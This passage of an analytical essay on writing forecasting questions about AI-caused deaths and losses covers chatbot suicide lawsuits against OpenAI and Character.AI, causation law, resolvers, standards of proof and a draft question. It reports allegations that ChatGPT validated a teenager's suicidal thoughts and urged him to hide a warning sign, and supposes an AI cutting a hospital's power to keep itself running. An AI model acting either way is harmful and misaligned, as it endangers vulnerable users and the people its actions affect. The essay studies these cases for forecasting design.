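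An approval should break the causal link only if the reviewer had a real chance to catch the error, as with the reviews in Carlini's question. If the reviewer knew that the target was a school and attacked anyway, the decision was the reviewer's own, and the software's mistake hardly mattered. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to decide, but it had only about a minute and little independent evidence, so its approval should not break the link to the misclassification. For Minab, the answer depends on what the reviewers saw, which the Pentagon has not made public.

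## Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Someone who has died by suicide after talking to a chatbot cannot explain how much it influenced them, whereas officers who approve a strike can say afterwards how much they relied on the software. The person may have been ill, lonely or under pressure long before the first conversation, and they carried out the final act themselves. Outsiders usually see only the parts of the conversations that one side chose to publish.

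By late 2026, families had brought dozens of lawsuits over such deaths, most of them against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death, though the cases have led to procedural rulings and a prominent settlement.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They also allege that ChatGPT validated his darkest thoughts, answered questions about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden.

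The family also blames OpenAI for inaction, alleging that its systems tracked Adam's decline but never ended a conversation, even though ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required the model to refuse to engage with self-harm. The family says new instructions then required it to stay in such conversations without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

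The family attributes this rise to the rule change, but the timing is weak evidence because a boy whose illness was getting worse might have turned to the chatbot more often even if the rules had not changed.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Claims Journal reports that, according to the company, Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform.

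Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out causation, just as the poisoned man's diseases didn't in the *Burrage* example. The resolver has to ask whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. The older guidelines provide a fairly clear baseline for comparison, which is a chatbot that refused to discuss the subject.

With such a chatbot, he would still have had his other sources of information, which weakens the claim about methods. This argument is weaker against the allegation about the hidden sign, because that allegation concerns a particular chance of rescue. Still, nobody can know whether he would have left the sign out or whether his family would have found it in time.

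The 100 referrals support both sides' arguments. ChatGPT often gave the advice a careful designer would want, but it also kept talking after repeated signs of danger. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero (2025) that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt harmful engagement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites the company's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which scored 100% on one measure of handling self-harm when testers sent a single message but 73.5% in longer dialogues.

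The public record of the chats is incomplete, so anyone who relies on the published excerpts is mostly comparing what the two sides chose to quote. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

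A San Francisco judge has since grouped the case with others. There were 13 at first, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Some of the suits concern other harm to users' mental health, so these numbers are not counts of deaths. Mondaq reported that the court in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation. The families were still pursuing their claims on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

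### The misuse defence

OpenAI also argues, in a filing quoted by TechSpot, that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" the harm. The company's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

OpenAI's wording covers any role for Adam's misuse, from a small contribution to the whole cause. If the misuse was only part of the cause, ChatGPT could have contributed too. So even if this defence succeeded, a resolver could not take it as proof that the chatbot made no difference.

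The same filing calls his use "unforeseeable", which is hard to reconcile with the terms, since a company that prohibits a use has evidently thought of it. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts examine warnings, safeguards and foreseeable misuse when they assess a design. The prohibition may count in OpenAI's favour as a warning, but it also suggests that the company could have designed the product to guard against the danger.

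OpenAI is using "misuse" to mean breaking the product's rules. A question that excludes misuse without defining it could leave out almost every suicide that follows a chatbot conversation about suicide, just as it could leave out most deaths involving driver assistance.

### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally held that a suicide broke the causal link between someone else's earlier negligence and the death, because the person had chosen to die. Under Hart and Honoré's account, a later act breaks the link only if it is free. This explains both the rule and its limits, because a person in a mental-health crisis may not be acting freely.

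American courts make exceptions, which vary by state. Defendants may be liable if their wrongdoing left the person too ill to understand or control the act. Hospitals and jails may be liable because they have a duty to protect people in their care. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court allowed claims against people who intended to cause serious distress, if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

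In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's highest court declined to impose a legal duty to prevent suicide on church counsellors who were not licensed therapists. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those counsellors. But *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. A product claim does not depend on a counselling relationship.

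Much will depend on what OpenAI could foresee. The company published figures on suicidal users in October 2025, six months after Adam died, so they are poor evidence of what it knew while he was alive. Its 2022 guidelines are better evidence. In them, OpenAI told the model to refuse to engage with self-harm, which shows that the company had recognised the general danger. The alleged tracking of Adam's messages is the best evidence on whether it could have foreseen the danger to him in particular.

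A death can be foreseeable even if the chatbot did not cause it. A court could also find that Adam's suicide broke the chain of legal causation, even though he would have lived without the conversations. As with the Benavides appeal, such a ruling would not settle a question that has only a but-for clause.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 at age 14 after using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, including claims that the design was defective and that the company had failed to warn users.

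At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Accounts also differ on whether the ruling settled that the chatbot is legally a product. The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) presents this as decided, but Mondaq describes it as still open.

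The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. A family may settle to avoid years of litigation. If most of these cases settle, a question that requires a court finding could resolve No even if chatbots had contributed to many deaths.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

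In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

The second allegation is more important for causation. Without ChatGPT, Soelberg might still have been delusional, but if his delusions would not have focused on his mother, she might still be alive. The misuse defence is also weaker here than in the Raine case because, even if Soelberg broke the terms of use, his mother was not the one using the chatbot. But her death followed another person's crime, which courts often treat as an intervening act unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

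Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal suit, which Law360 lists as *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. In April 2026 a judge let it continue alongside his mother's case in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge doubted the state case would settle the federal one. The ruling was procedural, and the two courts could still reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

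Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). To decide whether the failure to report caused the deaths, a resolver would have to judge whether the police would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had told them.

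### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that the states consider these harms foreseeable and accuse the company of misleading people about its safety testing.

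OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then. However, Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws. To win, a state generally has to show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, not that its product killed a particular person. A judgment for Idaho could therefore lead to headlines about suicide even if the court did not find that ChatGPT caused one.

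The size of a settlement can also be misleading. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its social networks. If OpenAI paid a similar amount to end a lawsuit over ChatGPT, the payment would be far above the $1 billion threshold in many forecasting questions, but it wouldn't measure the damage ChatGPT had done.

### A million users in distress

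In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another estimate put the share showing signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. Tuquero calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these figures amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These figures describe how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. People who are already suicidal may seek out a chatbot because it is free and always available, and some may feel better after talking to it. The figures also lack a comparison with similar people who did not use ChatGPT, which is needed to estimate relative risk.

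A chatbot with 800 million users would be linked to many deaths even if it were harmless. If its users died by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average, there would be 72,000 suicides among them each year, and many of these people would have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died.

If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1.4%, it would cause or prevent about 1,000 deaths a year, and researchers would struggle to detect either effect. If it raised the risk, the probability of causation for an average death would be only about 1.4%, so an all-or-nothing count could miss all 1,000 deaths.

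Individual transcripts can raise or lower that probability a great deal. A transcript showing that a user asked for help with a spreadsheet on the day he died would lower it. By contrast, the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, alleges that ChatGPT responded with an approving farewell when he indicated that he was about to end his life. That message is strong evidence of encouragement, but a resolver would still have to judge whether he would have lived if the chatbot had tried to stop him.

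### What the question clauses count

Manifold's question about $1 billion in losses lists a chatbot convincing 100 people to die by suicide as a qualifying incident. But the question covers only single events, so 100 deaths in different cities over a year might count as 100 separate incidents, even if all the people had used the same model.

The word "convinces" is also hard to apply. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped Adam, while OpenAI points to his years of earlier suicidal thoughts. A resolver could accept both accounts and decide that the chatbot had not convinced him because he was already considering suicide. It would be even harder to say that a chatbot convinced someone if it only failed to end a dangerous conversation.

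Manifold's 1,000-deaths question explicitly includes suicide, but the deaths must come from one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents". If a chatbot's effects count as diffuse, an investigation must also attribute a countable number of deaths primarily to the chatbot, and one that blamed depression and the chatbot equally might not meet that condition. The creator has agreed to add up separate deaths from driverless cars, which is some reason to expect the same for chatbots, but nobody has asked about suicides.

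PV50 excludes harm due entirely to human error or malice, but that exclusion might not apply to suicide, which is not obviously either. The resolver would still have to decide whether the AI was "the cause" of the deaths.

The table applies these clauses to three hypothetical patterns of deaths, each with enough deaths to meet every question's threshold. For PV50, the table covers only the condition about harm.

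| Pattern of deaths | $1 billion question | 1,000-deaths question | PV50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes a chatbot urge users to die, and an inquiry identifies those it persuaded within a week | Yes | Yes, if the inquiry names the chatbot as a primary cause | Yes |
| Courts find over a year that a chatbot contributed to many separate suicides, alongside illness | Probably not, because the deaths are cumulative | Doubtful, because contributing may not be enough and the deaths may not be linked | Open, because illness was also a cause |
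| A study finds more suicides among users than expected, but cannot identify which ones the chatbot caused | Probably not | Open, depending on whether the study ties the excess primarily to the chatbot | Open, because the deaths are only statistical |

The lawsuits so far look most like the second pattern, although no court has yet found this. A question writer who wants to include these deaths should state that separate suicides linked to the same system are counted together, and should specify whether the chatbot must have encouraged the person or whether failing to respond safely is enough.

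## Who decides, on what evidence and by when

The choice of resolver affects both the answer to a question and how long forecasters wait for it. No court seems to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused a death, so a question that depends on a court finding would still be open. A question that could be resolved from press reports might have been resolved soon after the first lawsuit, perhaps wrongly.

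### Seven possible resolvers

| Resolver | Cost to the platform | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's author | Almost none | Days once the evidence is public | Poor if the author has bet |
| Platform staff | Low, if the facts are simple | Days once the evidence is public | Usually good |
| Expert panel | High | Weeks or months | Good if members have no ties to AI companies |
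| Official report | None | Often one to four years after the event | Varies, since a state may investigate its own airline or army |
| Court | None | Often more than five years | Good, but many cases settle |
| Press reports | Almost none | Hours or days | Depends on who talks to reporters |
| Token holders | Low | About two to six days | Poor if large holders have bet |

A question's author knows what it was meant to measure and can answer traders' queries. Oleg Eterevsky promised not to bet on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But people were already trading when he ruled, in February 2025, on disasters that a person tells an AI to cause, so anyone who had assumed a different rule had been forecasting a different question.

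Metaculus lets only its administrators resolve questions, and its *Rules for Competitions* give the platform "sole discretion" over the final answer. Staff can still miss facts. One question was about whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already added one before the question opened, so Metaculus had to resolve the question as ambiguous.

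Two platforms can also reach different answers from the same facts. In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B danced onstage during the Super Bowl halftime show. Polymarket, where people bet real money, decided that this was a performance, while its rival Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that at least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC. Whether AI "caused" a death or damage is harder to judge than whether someone "performed", so platforms could easily disagree about AI questions too.

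Expert panels are better suited to judging what would have happened without an AI system. Metaculus calls its panels Resolution Councils and reserves them for questions that could be in the top 1% for impact. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers, took requests from other forecasting projects. It promised to reply within a week, but only about whether it could take the case. Few questions about AI harm have reached a panel, so there is little record of how well panels handle them.

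Official investigators and courts have better access to evidence than journalists, but they can contradict each other or themselves, as they did over Air France 447. Press reports come out quickly but can be misleading. After the strike on the school in Minab, early articles disagreed about the role of the targeting software, and one later headline named only AI as a cause.

### Votes by token holders

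Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to people who hold a digital token called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of 2 hours to 2 days. If somebody does, the token holders vote over another 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

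Voting by token holders is fast, but it rewards agreement more than accuracy. A voter who is 70% sure that AI caused a disaster, but expects most others to vote No, does better by voting No. DL News saw a message in which a token holder admitted to voting against their own view of a market. It also found that in 26 of 30 recent disputes, the winning answer had at least 95% of the vote. Some of that agreement may be because the answers were obvious.

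Voting power is also concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide an outcome. Critics worry that large holders could collude with bettors. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of this and that manipulation would make the token worthless. That prospect deters manipulation, but less so for a holder whose bet is worth more than their tokens.

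The best-known dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The market first resolved Yes, then changed to No after UMA intervened, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Both answers drew accusations of manipulation.

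Clearer wording might have prevented that dispute, but perhaps not most others. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among about 140,000 on Polymarket. They gave four AI models the rules of disputed and undisputed events and asked which would lead to disputes. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from late, incomplete or conflicting evidence. The models may have failed to detect ambiguities in the rules, but the conclusion fits AI disasters well, because evidence about them often takes years to appear.

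AI models did better at settling disputes. With web access, the best one agreed with the token holders' vote in 89.6% of 259 cases. The vote may have been wrong, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. A model from the company whose product is under investigation would also be a poor judge. For now, AI models seem more useful for gathering evidence on harm than for deciding what caused it.

### Whether AI caused it, or whether someone said so

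"Did the software cause the death?" and "Did the safety board name the software as a cause?" can have different answers. A resolver can settle the second question by reading the board's report, but the answer also depends on what the board usually blames and how it words its findings.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Uber crash in Tempe did not mention the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian. A question about whether the software was a but-for cause should probably resolve Yes, while one about whether the official statement named that failure should resolve No. Two bodies can also disagree about a cause, as American and Egyptian authorities did over EgyptAir 990, so the criteria should name the body whose finding counts.

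Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* treats a source named in a question as only a way to find the true answer, unless the author stresses otherwise. The checklist also warns against questions that depend on someone using particular words, such as whether any US federal body would conclude by June 2022 that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. People under pressure tend to choose vague language, and forecasters then argue about whether it counts. A regulator that had approved a dangerous AI system would be under similar pressure.

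The checklist makes an exception for formal terms such as "probable cause", which the NTSB has to determine. A company running a chatbot usually has no duty to determine a cause, so a question about whether it admits causing deaths mostly measures its legal strategy.

Asking what an official body will say makes sense for predicting regulation or lawsuits. For a question about the harm itself, it is better to treat the official report as evidence and have a panel resolve the question if the report doesn't address the AI's role.

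### How sure the resolver must be

A resolver also needs a standard of proof, which is how sure they must be before answering Yes. Three common choices are "more likely than not", "clear evidence" and "no credible dispute". The first means a probability above 50%. The others have no agreed number, but "clear evidence" could, for example, mean at least 75%.

Suppose ten disasters occur, and a well-informed panel estimates the probability that AI caused each one: 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 65%, 55%, 45%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If these estimates are accurate, AI caused about 5.5 of the disasters. The more-likely-than-not standard gives six Yes answers, close to that total, while requiring clear evidence gives only three.

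The number of Yes answers under "no credible dispute" depends on who objects. A company with good lawyers and a plausible expert has something close to a veto. The standard can still be met, as it was when Ethiopia, France and the US all accepted that MCAS was a cause of the Ethiopian crash.

Metaculus accepts that a high burden of proof favours No, but allows questions that set one if there is a clear way to reach both Yes and No. A strict standard suits a question about whether something new has definitely happened. A question meant to measure how often AI does harm should use "more likely than not". Manifold's question about 1,000 deaths does this for borderline cases, which it resolves on the "balance of evidence".

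If a question has several resolvers, the criteria must also specify how to combine their views. For example, if three panellists give probabilities of 45%, 55% and 70% that AI caused a disaster, their mean is 56.7%.

| Probability needed for Yes | Majority vote | Mean probability | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 56% | No | Yes | No |
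| Above 75% | No | No | No |

A majority vote is harder for one person to manipulate than a mean. If the most sceptical panellist said 5% instead of 45%, the mean would fall to 43.3% and the answer would change from Yes to No at the 50% threshold, but the majority would still say Yes. Unanimity lets any one member block a Yes, so it works badly with a standard that is already strict. A majority vote on "more likely than not" is the best default, and publishing each panellist's probability would show how close the decision was.

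### Forecasting what a panel will say

In intersubjective resolution, forecasters predict the answer that a group of people will give later. This makes it possible to score forecasts on questions that no measurement can settle, or to score them sooner. A forecast of human extinction can't be scored after the event, but forecasters can predict the probability of extinction that another group will give in a year. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that this adds "layers of indirection" and more work for whoever runs the questions.

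The LEAP survey used this method in 2025 when it asked what percentage of its panellists would describe AI progress as rapid in 2030. titotal criticised the question itself as well as the mistake in reporting the answers. The question asks for a share of people, so the best answer depends on how the survey scores it. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The best answer is about 36%, the weighted average, if the survey scores by squared error, but 20%, the more likely result, if it scores by absolute error.

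Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. If so, correcting the report's wording can't fix the data, because nobody knows how each respondent read the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute defended the method because it wanted to check the panel's accuracy later, and people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger of the Institute argued that a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give useful information by predicting what the other experts will say. He added that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, so this question had little effect on them.

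titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable and that the rest of the results could stand, but considered questions that nobody can score valuable too. A single prediction about a panel can't reveal what the forecaster believes about AI. Someone might give a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" because they think rapid progress is 50% likely, or because they think the panel will answer at random.

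Asking for more information can separate these beliefs. Let *f* be the forecast that a panel will blame AI for a disaster, *a* the chance that it does so if AI was the cause, and *b* the chance that it does so if AI was not. The forecaster's own probability that AI was the cause is then

*p* = (*f* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If *f* is 36%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, *p* is about 23%. If *a* and *b* are equal, the panel's answer does not depend on the truth, and the formula has no solution. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own view and adding scoreable questions about the panel. That is also the best approach for AI harm, although it makes surveys longer.

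### How long to wait

The event, the evidence and the resolution can all have different dates. Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June, according to The Defiant (2026). Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the question No. During the dispute, a share that would pay $1 if the question resolved Yes cost only 12 cents.

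*Whether Is Not When* (2026) avoids part of this problem by dating each Polymarket event by the first web report that meets the market's rule, rather than by when the market resolved. Question writers need to distinguish these two dates in advance.

Forecasting questions about AI have often left no time for evidence to emerge. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered attacks before 2025 in which language models played an important part. It closed and resolved No on 31 December 2024, when investigators could hardly have found out how someone had prepared an attack that week.

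Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires the incident to happen and be publicly documented by 31 December 2026. When a trader asked about incidents that came to light later, the creator replied that any incident in 2026 counts. But under the written criteria, an incident on 20 December that reporters uncovered in January would not count.

Official findings usually take much longer than a few weeks. The table gives the number of years from each event to the first full official finding or verdict on its cause, and to the latest reversal or major addition.

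| Event | First finding | Latest reversal or addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 flash crash | 0.4 | 6.5, when Sarao admitted contributing |
| Lion Air 610 | 1.0 | None |
| Uber crash in Tempe | 1.7 | None |
| EgyptAir 990 | 2.4 | None, but Egypt still disagrees |
| Air France 447 | 3.1 | 17.0, when a court convicted both companies |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 3.8 | None |
| Tesla crash in Key Largo | 6.3 | None, but an appeal is pending |

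The median time to a first finding is 2.4 years. If a finding takes that long and a five-year question requires it by the same deadline as the event, only disasters in the first 2.6 years can count. With a 10% chance of a disaster each year, this requirement lowers the correct forecast from 41% to 24%.

A waiting period prevents this. Four years after the event deadline would have been enough for six of the seven cases, and one year for only two. These cases are famous and may not be typical, but four years seems reasonable for a question that requires an official finding. If a panel can decide from the available evidence, one year should usually be enough. The question can still resolve Yes as soon as a qualifying finding appears, and it can resolve No after six months if there is no plausible candidate.

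No practical waiting period would have been long enough to cover the reversal over Air France 447. The criteria should therefore use the latest final finding in force when the waiting period ends, even if an appeal is pending, and ignore later changes. They should exclude preliminary reports, which are often not meant to assign causes. Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time, but a new verdict many years later doesn't make the original resolution wrong in that sense.

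### When the evidence never settles it

If the waiting period ends without a clear answer, the question can resolve No, be annulled, or pay out a fraction. Each rule leads to a different forecast. Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance of a disaster that AI clearly caused, a 30% chance of one in which AI's role remains unclear, and a 50% chance of neither. The trader's forecast would be 20% if unclear cases resolve No, about 29% if they are annulled, and 35% if they pay out half.

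| Rule for an unclear case | Fair price of a Yes share |
|---|---|
| No by default | 20% |
| Annulment, with refunds | 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29% |
| Pays half | 20 + 30 / 2, or 35% |

If unclear cases are annulled, nobody wins or loses on them, so forecasters can leave them out of the calculation. When a question has no clear way to resolve No, and so can only resolve Yes or be annulled, the correct forecast is close to 100%, however unlikely a Yes is. Metaculus warns question writers about this bias.

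When a trader asked Eterevsky to resolve the question to a percentage instead of annulling it, he replied that fine-grained percentages would be too subjective. That objection is fair when one person chooses the number, but weaker if the criteria specify in advance that the payout will be the median probability from a panel. With the three panellists at 45%, 55% and 70%, a Yes share would pay 55 cents on the dollar.

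Some platforms, including Metaculus, can't give a Yes-or-No question a fractional result. Polymarket had a similar problem when Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Its system could mark only one outcome as true, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) points out.

The best rule depends on why the case is unclear. If competent investigators looked for a role for AI and didn't find one, resolving the question No is fair. If the decisive records are secret or lost, as they may be after a military strike, resolving it No would reward anyone who withheld them, so annulment is better. A fractional payout makes most sense when a panel has seen the evidence and still can't agree.

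## Writing the question and testing it on past cases

A question writer has to settle all of these points before forecasting opens, in a text short enough for people to read. The model question below is a draft about a single event that kills at least 50 people. Testing it on six past cases will show which clause needs rewriting.

### The draft text

**Will AI contribute to an event that kills at least 50 people between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031?**

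1. *AI system.* An AI system is software with at least one component trained on data, if that component affected what the software did in the event. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count. For example, the original MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX would not count.
2. *Event.* One action, failure or coordinated attack must kill at least 50 people, in one place or several. The first death must fall within the dates in the title (UTC). Deaths more than 90 days after the first do not count, and neither do combatants whom an armed force meant to kill.
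3. *Contribution.* AI contributed if at least 50 fewer people would have died had the AI system behaved as a careful developer would have designed it to, with everything up to that point unchanged. If someone used the system to kill, the panel imagines instead that the system refused to help. If two causes acted together and either alone would have been enough, both contributed.
4. *Human review.* An event does not count if a person who approved the AI's output, or was responsible for supervising the system, had the information, authority and time to prevent the deaths.
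5. *Intention.* If the question resolves Yes, one of these answers applies to the first event that the panel accepts:
   - **Intended by a person.** Someone meant to kill the victims. Mistaking them for combatants does not count as meaning to kill them, and neither does suicide.
   - **Pursued by the AI.** No person meant to kill the victims, but the AI system caused the deaths by pursuing an aim, or using means, that its operators had not authorised.
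   - **Intended by neither.**
   - **Undetermined.** No other answer has a majority on the panel.
6. *Decision.* The platform names three panellists and two reserves before forecasting opens. None of them may bet on the question or have financial ties to an AI developer. Each votes on whether the event, more likely than not, meets clauses 1 to 4 together, and the majority decides. Official reports, court records and news articles are evidence but do not bind the panel.
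7. *Deadline and default.* The question resolves Yes as soon as the panel accepts an event. Otherwise it resolves No on December 31, 2032, or up to three years later if an unfinished official investigation could change the answer. If secret or lost evidence prevents the panel from deciding about a plausible event, and no other event qualifies, the platform annuls the question.

### Wording that the draft rejects

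The first clause could have drawn on California's 2025 law on advanced AI, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers systems that "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A trader could argue that MCAS did this when it read a sensor and moved the tail. It is usually easier to check whether a component was trained on data. Atherton and McGregor let an AI system include written rules, human operators and whole workflows. That works for an archive, but a forecasting question that did the same could count an operator's mistake as an error by the AI.

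The California law also sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so a crash with 5 deaths and 46 serious injuries would be large enough. The draft counts only deaths because countries define serious injury differently. It dates the event by the first death, so it includes the collapse in 2031 of a bridge that an AI designed in 2026. The law exempts lawful federal government activity, but a panel can more easily judge whom a strike was meant to kill than whether it was lawful.

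The law's causal test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, but the law doesn't specify what to compare the event with. The draft also avoids "malfunction", because a system can kill people while working as designed, as MCAS did. If the comparison removed the AI altogether, the panel would have to guess who would have done its job. "A primary cause" would be reasonable for a stricter question, but this one is meant to include contributions that investigators consider secondary.

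The refusal rule in the third clause applies to misuse. Like Eterevsky's answer about bombs, it excludes attacks that a manual would have made possible anyway. California's law has a similar effect because it excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere.

A rule for human review is harder to write. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post comparing forecasts, two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. That would exclude most accidents with supervised systems. Carlini's sign-off rule can also exclude too much. The draft therefore excludes deaths on the basis of human review only if the reviewer had a real chance to prevent them.

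The answer "pursued by the AI" can apply even if the AI wasn't aiming to kill anyone. If an AI cut off a hospital's electricity to keep itself running, the deaths might be only a side effect, but most people would still call this misalignment.

The draft uses a panel partly to avoid relying on a single source. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had an expert check 100 machine-written questions by hand. Three had to be annulled, all because the expected data were unavailable. The paper puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

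Panellists vote on the first four clauses together because findings that are each probable can be improbable in combination. Suppose a panellist is 70% sure that the software was AI and 70% sure that it contributed. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. Voting clause by clause would give a Yes, even though the whole claim is slightly more likely to be false than true.

The deadline is a compromise, because a fixed wait of four years would delay every No, even if nothing remotely relevant had happened.

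### Making the answers add up

The parent question is whether AI contributed, and the four answers about intention are its children. If the parent resolves Yes, exactly one child applies, so the children's probabilities must add up to the parent's.

| Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Intended by a person | 8% |
| Pursued by the AI | 3% |
| Intended by neither | 7% |
| Undetermined | 2% |
| **Parent resolves Yes** | **20%** |
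| Parent resolves No | 80% |

If a forecaster thinks accidents are more likely and raises "intended by neither" from 7% to 12%, the parent's probability must rise to 25% unless another child's probability falls. There is a 3% to 5% chance that the first accepted event is one that the AI pursued and no person intended, depending on how many of the undetermined cases belong in that category.

When each cause has its own question, the forecasts often don't add up to 100%. Metaculus's Ragnarök series asks whether each of several causes would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. At one point the forecasts for seven causes added up to 132%. Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post about the series, urged care with such sums because different people forecast each question and because more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100. The draft avoids the second problem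 by applying the child questions only to the first event that the panel accepts.

The choice of format can solve the first problem. Metaculus does not make the forecasts in a question group add up to 100%, even when only one of the outcomes can happen. Its multiple-choice format does, as *Metaculus Introduces Multiple Choice Questions* explains. The best format here is therefore one multiple-choice question with the four children and "no qualifying event" as options. The parent's probability is then 100% minus the probability of "no qualifying event".

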